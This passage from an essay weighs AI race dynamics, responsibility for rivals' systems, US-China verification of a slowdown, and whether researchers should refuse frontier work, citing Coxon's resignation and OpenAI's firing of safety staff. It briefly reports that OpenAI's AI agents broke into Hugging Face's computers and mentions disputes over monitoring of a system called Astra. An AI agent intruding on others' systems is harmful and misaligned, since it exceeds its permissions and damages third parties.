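which means whenever q is above 20 percent.

Fear of the rival changes this a great deal. Suppose that a surviving world led by the rival is worth half as much to us as one led by our own country, and a world in which neither rushed is worth three-quarters as much. We should then hold back only if we are at least 63 percent confident that the rival will too. If a world led by the rival is worth nothing to us, and one in which neither rushed is worth half, we should rush even if we are certain that the rival will hold back. Political hostility can therefore sustain a race more than doubts about the rival's safety methods do.

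Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger might race regardless of what it expects others to do. He also warns that expecting others to defect can be self-fulfilling, since each side races because it expects the other to.

### Responsibility for what a rival builds

A company might argue that if it stops building frontier AI, someone worse will build it. Whether this justifies continuing depends on how much weight the company should give to harm that others do. Bazargan compares three answers to the same question about war.

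In his example, a government is killing civilians in a weaker country, and only an invasion can stop it. After the invasion, remnants of the defeated army murder fellow citizens to deter others from cooperating with the invaders. He gives no figures, but suppose the invaders save 10,000 people and kill 100 bystanders, and the remnants murder 6,000. Suppose also that killing one innocent person is justified only if it saves at least 20.

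The philosopher Robert Holmes's position implies that the murders do not count against the invaders at all. In that case, the invasion needs to save only 2,000 people and is easily justified. If the murders count as heavily as the invaders' own killings, it would have to save 122,000 people, so it is wrong. On Bazargan's view, the murders count only at their ordinary weight, so the invasion would have to save 8,000 people and is narrowly justified.

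The table applies these answers to a company with Carlsmith's figures. The company's system has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and the rival's has a 60 percent chance. Harm the company causes counts at ten times its ordinary weight, and one unit of harm is everyone's death at ordinary weight.

| How the rival's harm counts | Expected harm if the company builds | Expected harm if it stops | Verdict |
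|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5 | 0 | Stop |
| As heavily as the company's own | 5 | 6 | Build |
| At its ordinary weight | 5 | 0.6 | Stop |

On Bazargan's view, the company could justify building only if its system had less than a 6 percent chance of killing everyone, and being slightly safer than the rival would not be enough.

This verdict seems too harsh. Bazargan is concerned with harms that an attack provokes, and an attack usually kills some people to save others. Here, the same people are at risk whether the company or its rival builds first. Someone who faces a 60 percent chance of death from the rival's system would prefer a 50 percent chance from the company's, so that person seems to have no complaint if the company builds first. When building first lowers everyone's risk, the harm the company causes arguably should not carry extra weight, and the company should build.

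But if the rival builds its system anyway, people face both dangers. If the two systems fail independently, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4), or 80 percent, compared with 60 percent if the company stops. Building first therefore lowers everyone's risk only if the company's system would prevent the rival's from being built or protect people against it. Amodei writes that AI is likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. That is plausible for finding security flaws, but nobody has shown that a careful company's superintelligence could contain a careless one's.

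A company that considers how rivals would respond if it didn't build must also consider how they would respond if it did. Its progress may give them models to copy and a reason to hurry. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one nation's defensive steps look like aggression to another and provoke an arms race. If building makes rivals build sooner and less carefully, some of the harm they do should count against building.

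Bazargan also argues that people who deliberately get others to kill for them are about as responsible as if they had done the killing. So a company could not clear itself of responsibility by halting its own training and paying a less careful developer to do the same work.

### What the US and China have agreed

At a summit in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text says "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

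In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US had tightened its limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China just before they met. The published accounts mention no limit on the AI systems either country may train.

An incident channel could still be useful. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, American officials could use the channel to explain that their government had not ordered an attack. Each government would also learn from such exchanges how seriously the other takes a loss of control, which it would need to know before agreeing to a slowdown.

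Amodei's position has moved since January. In September, he proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, with proper attention to verification. In November, he praised the incident channel. But he still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and he wants the US to keep its export controls.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by ABC News, asks what cooperation would look like if the US also restricts China's access to computing power. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) offers one answer. Salib thinks China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so he wants the US to use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both sides. The US could then trade away export controls, which Amodei instead treats as a way to keep the lead. But the threats could convince China that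 a slowdown is only containment, as its newspapers already say.

### Could each side check the other?

Neither government would keep to a slowdown for long if it could not tell whether the other was cheating. Frontier AI needs enormous numbers of specialized chips from a specific supply chain. This dependence offers the best opportunity for checking, and Carlsmith considers it a significant source of leverage.

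*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) distinguishes methods a country can use alone from those that need the other's cooperation. A country acting alone can look for large data centers in satellite pictures and estimate their electricity use. If the two countries cooperated, they could register chips as they leave the factory and send inspectors to confirm where they are. Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing, since the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. Data centers could keep records of their work, and inspectors could rerun a sample of that work to check the records.

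Such checks don't have to catch everything. A secret site with one-twentieth of a country's chips would need about 20 months for a training run that all the country's chips together could finish in one month. Inspectors who reliably found large sites could therefore prevent most cheating that would matter, even if they missed small ones.

Simpler limits would be easier to check. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the US and China cap the electrical capacity of new data centers. Some AI safety researchers go further and suggest that each side destroy a large share of its chips. They think governments could verify and enforce a slowdown, although this would probably be much harder than enforcing the easiest arms control treaties. They see a lack of political will as the main obstacle. This is a fair reply to the doubts Amodei expressed in January, since he gave little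 argument that enforcement was impossible.

The technical weakness of counting chips is that it does not limit better methods. Suppose that more computing power and better methods each make training three times as effective every year, or nine times together. Freezing the number of chips would halve the pace of progress, from two threefold gains a year to one. If AI researchers then doubled the speed at which methods improved, progress would return to its old pace. A shortage of chips would slow those AI researchers too, but a treaty that counted only chips could gradually stop working while both sides obeyed it. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

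### Stopping alone, or only together

Conditional opponents disagree about how to answer the objection that rivals will keep building. Some oppose building by their own side whatever rivals do. A national ban such as the Sanders–Casar bill would put this position into practice, because it would stop American companies whether or not Chinese ones followed. Others oppose building by their own side only if rivals stop too, and PauseAI's treaty fits this position.

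Stopping alone can be reasonable even if rivals continue. Carlsmith lists possible motives, including refusing to be the one who destroys humanity, easing the pressure to race, and following the policy one hopes everyone in the same position would follow. A company that dropped out could also keep publishing safety research for the others to use. Carlsmith is more hopeful about national regulation than about international agreements. A national law would at least stop a company's domestic rivals, which partly answers the objection that others will keep building.

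These findings should move people between the two positions:

| Claim | Would support stopping alone | Would support stopping only together |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals would continue | China starts to limit its own frontier training | China keeps training at full speed through an American slowdown |
| Their systems would be more dangerous | The same tests find both countries' models equally hard to control | The same tests find Chinese models much harder to control |
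| Stopping would not influence them | Chinese progress slows when there are fewer new American models to copy | Chinese developers keep up their pace without copying |

The last row is the easiest to investigate now. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models, so researchers could watch whether Chinese models improve more slowly during the pause. This would be a weak test because Chinese developers can still copy other American models. A pause in releases by all the leading American companies would be much more informative, and they would give up less than if they paused training.

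On present evidence, a short American slowdown is easier to defend than a long one. It could give up only part of the US lead and would show China that the US is willing to hold back. A pause of several years by the US alone would need a further argument, either that China would follow or that two countries building superintelligence would be much more dangerous than one.

People who oppose building only if others stop too object to nothing their own side does until their rivals agree, so in practice their position has the same effect as supporting development. Carlsmith criticizes people who admit that humanity may need restraint to survive but reject it anyway, because in the cases where survival does require restraint, "our plan is to die". Supporters of a joint pause can avoid this criticism if they press for negotiations now and say what level of danger would lead them to stop alone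 if the negotiations failed. On Carlsmith's figures, that level would depend less on how dangerous their own system was than on whether building it first would stop anyone else from building one.

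## Refusing to work on frontier AI

Most people who think it is too early for anyone to build frontier AI have no say over what companies or countries do. An employee of an AI company can at least decide whether to take part. When Rawls wrote about contingent pacifism, he had in mind a similar decision, whether to serve in the army.

### Objecting to one war

A selective conscientious objector refuses to fight in a particular war but might fight in others. During the Vietnam War, American law exempted only people "conscientiously opposed to participation in war in any form". One man, Gillette, refused to report for the draft, although he said he would fight to defend the country or in a peacekeeping war under the United Nations. Another, Negre, concluded after his infantry training that his Catholic faith forbade him to fight in Vietnam. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme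 Court ruled against both men, eight to one, though nobody questioned their sincerity.

The Court was mainly worried about fairness. Almost any complaint could count as an objection to a particular war, so draft boards would struggle to tell conscience from ordinary political disagreement. An articulate man might be exempted when a less articulate man with the same complaint was not. The Court added that such an objection depends on the objector's view of the facts, and that events can overturn it. It accepted that Congress could reasonably have exempted selective objectors, but held that the Constitution did not require this.

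The point about changing events applies to every contingent position, since each depends on facts that could change. Malament replies in *Selective Conscientious Objection and the Gillette Decision* (1972) that changeable beliefs are a reason to review an exemption periodically, as draft boards already did for medical and hardship cases. Some British socialists who at first opposed the Second World War may have changed their minds when Germany invaded the Soviet Union, but this would not make their earlier objection insincere.

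Malament also points out that the Court did not explicitly reject the claim of a contingent pacifist, who would fight in a just war but expects never to see one. In 1955 the Court upheld an exemption for a Jehovah's Witness who would fight only in a war commanded by God, because God had commanded none since biblical times. But it later declined to hear the case of a Catholic who believed that no war had ever been just or could be. It is hard to see why the first man had a better claim than the second.

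AI researchers aren't conscripted, so they can leave without an exemption. An AI company could also let its staff refuse particular projects more easily than a draft board could excuse a soldier, because it can move a researcher to other work without forcing anyone to take their place. A draft board that excuses one man may have to conscript another, so it has to be sure that the first man's reasons are good. Malament's advice about periodic review is still useful, though. Researchers who refuse because of present conditions should decide what would have to change for them to return.

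### Volunteers who know the risk

In a passage that Narveson quotes, May argues that soldiers should refuse to fight because war carries too great a risk of killing people who have a right not to be killed. *Contingent Pacifism and the Moral Risks of Participating in War* adds that soldiers often cannot tell whether their war is unjust. May treats this uncertainty as a reason to refuse, though people usually offer it as an excuse for fighting.

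McMahan rejects contingent pacifism but agrees that uncertainty is often a poor excuse. Soldiers know that many wars are unjust and that most people who fight in them believe their own war is just. So they have good reason to investigate before they kill anyone, but few do. Fear of punishment is often a poor excuse too. Many Americans who thought the Vietnam War was wrong could have gone to Canada or Sweden, or to prison, which was safer than combat. McMahan thinks many of them fought mainly because refusing seemed shameful, and quotes the veteran Tim O'Brien: "men killed, and died, because they were embarrassed not to". In McMahan's view, ignorance and duress usually reduce soldiers' blame without removing it.

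Volunteer soldiers also chose to enlist. In *The Moral Responsibility of Volunteer Soldiers*, McMahan (2013) argues that they risk becoming instruments of injustice, either by failing to recognize that a war is unjust or by knowingly fighting in an unjust war. He concludes that there is a moral presumption against enlisting, which is stronger in Sudan than in Sweden. But countries need armies, so he proposes giving volunteers a legal right to refuse particular wars. A reply in Boston Review objects that a state would then have to admit that its cause might justify refusal.

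AI researchers have less excuse than soldiers because they volunteered, they see new systems before the public does, and nobody will imprison them for leaving. Foreign staff are under the most pressure to stay, since a researcher in the US on an H-1B work visa who loses a job has 60 days to find another sponsor. Giving up a very large salary is a sacrifice, but hardly duress for someone who could earn a good living elsewhere.

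Ignorance is a better excuse for researchers than duress is. A German soldier in 1939 could have worked out that Poland was no threat to Germany, but a researcher who studies AI risk for a year may still not know how large it is, because the experts disagree so much. Someone who has studied the question carefully and concluded that the danger is tiny has a good excuse, even if the conclusion turns out to be wrong. People who think the danger is large and help make AI more capable anyway will find McMahan's argument much harder to answer.

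McMahan concludes that soldiers in an unjust war are morally liable to be attacked by those defending themselves. This part of his argument does not apply to researchers. They are not attacking anyone, and governments can stop their work by law, so nothing in the argument justifies violence against them.

Researchers also contribute less directly to any deaths than soldiers do. McMahan thinks that civilians who support an unjust war bear much less responsibility than soldiers, because their contributions are small and depend on what other people do. But a small share of an enormous harm can still be large. If a system has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people, and 10,000 people share the responsibility equally, each is responsible for 8,200 expected deaths. The same 10,000 people would also share the credit for any lives the system was expected to save.

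### Does refusing need less evidence than a ban?

A resignation has much smaller effects than a government ban on an industry, but that difference alone does not mean it requires less evidence. Suppose again that an unsafe system would do 99 times as much harm as a needless pause, so pausing is justified if the danger is above 1 percent. A researcher who does a thousandth of the work might remove a thousandth of the danger by leaving, but would also give up a thousandth of the benefit. The ratio is still 99 to 1, so the threshold is still 1 percent.

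A better reason is that researchers who stay help cause any catastrophe that follows, while those who leave only stop helping to produce the benefits. If harm they help cause counts ten times as much, the threshold for leaving falls to about 0.1 percent. As with a company's decision to stop, this extra weight supports resigning better than it supports a ban, which would also bind everyone who disagrees with it. So a person who puts the danger at 0.5 percent could consistently refuse to build frontier AI and also oppose a law against building it.

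Some refusals need even less evidence. *Personal Pacifism* (Kemp, 1995) discusses people who refuse to fight without claiming that fighting would be wrong for everyone. Thomas Aquinas, for instance, thought priests should not fight even in just wars, because shedding blood did not suit their office, but should encourage others to fight. A researcher could similarly feel unsuited to work that might kill people, without believing that others should stop.

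Refusing for personal reasons works only if some people do not refuse. The early Christian writer Origen wanted everyone to become a Christian and no Christian to fight, which raised the question of who would defend a mostly Christian community. Similarly, if every careful researcher refused to work on frontier AI, careless ones would build it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years working on pre-training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) explains that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate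 for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build frontier AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) adds that he urged other staff to rethink their work.

Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic equity. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but he had little to gain from a warning that criticized both companies.

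Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about what would happen next, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". His case rests partly on a prediction about incentives. Such a prediction could be enough to justify one person's resignation, but a ban would need stronger evidence, such as records of companies skipping safety checks.

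Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed at the company.

Coxon and Hubinger may disagree partly because Coxon's job was to make models more capable, while Hubinger's is to make them safer. The American draft law made a similar distinction by letting an objector do noncombatant service, or civilian work if his conscience ruled out even that. Like noncombatant service, safety research may both protect people and help the organization carry on. Anthropic can release a model sooner if its safety researchers solve problems that would have delayed it.

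### A pledge to stop together

In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a way for researchers to stop capabilities work together. Each would pledge to stop for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier company signed the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would publish the number of signatures at each company, without naming the companies, and would keep the signers' names secret until the pledge took effect.

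The proposal does not give values for N or K. It suggests including seven companies, two of them Chinese, and any of the seven could block the pledge by falling short of N. If each had a 70 percent chance of reaching N, and these chances were independent, the pledge would have about an 8 percent chance of taking effect. Leaving out the Chinese companies would raise this to about 17 percent, but those two could then keep working at full speed. Rising numbers at one company might encourage people at another, so the actual chances could be higher.

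In practice, the organizers would also have to confirm where people work without alerting their employers, and the proposal says there is probably no risk-free way to do this. Signers could lose their jobs or visas, and Chinese researchers might attract their government's attention as well.

The pledge would take effect after a set number of signatures, even without any new finding about AI. The proposal also claims that the case for government action would grow stronger whether the pledge succeeded or failed, because failure would show that researchers are reluctant to act. But failure could also mean that they do not think the danger is great enough. The survey the proposal recommends doing first could help distinguish these explanations if it included a question on whether people who would not sign fear losing their jobs or are unconvinced by the risk.

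### Would someone else do the work?

If a company would replace a departing researcher with someone just as good, the practical case for leaving is weaker, but so is the practical case for staying, because the replacement would also do whatever good the researcher hoped to do. The prospect of being replaced also doesn't answer a researcher who objects to taking part in the harm personally.

Nobody seems to have measured how replaceable frontier researchers are. Anthropic's entry-level salaries of around $400,000 suggest that suitable people are scarce. A company can replace someone who refuses by hiring from a rival, but the industry is still one person short unless a newcomer fills the rival's vacancy.

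AI may soon make individual researchers easier to replace. If the 1.8-fold speed-up in METR's pilot experiment held for all research, a team that switched to a newer model could lose 44 percent of its members and still work at its old pace. Their departure would still matter, because the team would have worked faster with them. In the comments on the pledge proposal, one reader suggested that progress might come to depend more on computing resources than on researchers. The proposal's author replied that companies still need their researchers, but that researchers may not be able to have a major impact for much longer.

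The best test would compare similar projects after some lose important staff. If the projects that lost staff still finished on time, that would support the replacement argument, while long vacancies and missed deadlines would undermine it.

### Can people inside change the company?

Others stay because they hope to influence what their company does. Samin says in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that dozens of people improve AI capabilities at Anthropic because they think it is good for Anthropic to be at the frontier, but would not do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Like selective objectors, they judge each company separately. Samin thinks they are wrong about Anthropic and that their work does more harm than good.

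OpenAI's dismissal of three safety team members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and program manager Jasmine Wang, in October 2026 is evidence both for and against this argument. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. Outsiders could not have done that job, and METR's report is one of the best public sources about the attack.

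OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details.

The three gave different accounts of why OpenAI had dismissed them. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was because of how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to the press and warned that the dismissals were making colleagues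 afraid to speak.

Without the details, outsiders can't tell who is right. Both sides could be partly right if Korbak broke a confidentiality rule while doing his job. An independent review of his messages to METR would be much better evidence than another statement from either side. The letter also expressed concern that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI's November agreement with METR is evidence against the first concern, but the second remains possible because METR's access is limited.

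The strongest evidence for staying would be documented cases in which employees' objections changed a company's decision even though the change put the company at some disadvantage. Evidence that companies repeatedly overrule or dismiss employees who object, or that worried employees become less willing to object as their equity grows, would undermine the case for staying.

People can also have influence by leaving. Coxon's resignation announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day, and it prompted Hubinger to say publicly that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But Coxon can resign from Anthropic only once, while Hubinger can keep raising objections as long as he works there. Someone who stays for this reason could write down which decisions they hope to change and by when, then leave if they have changed none of them.
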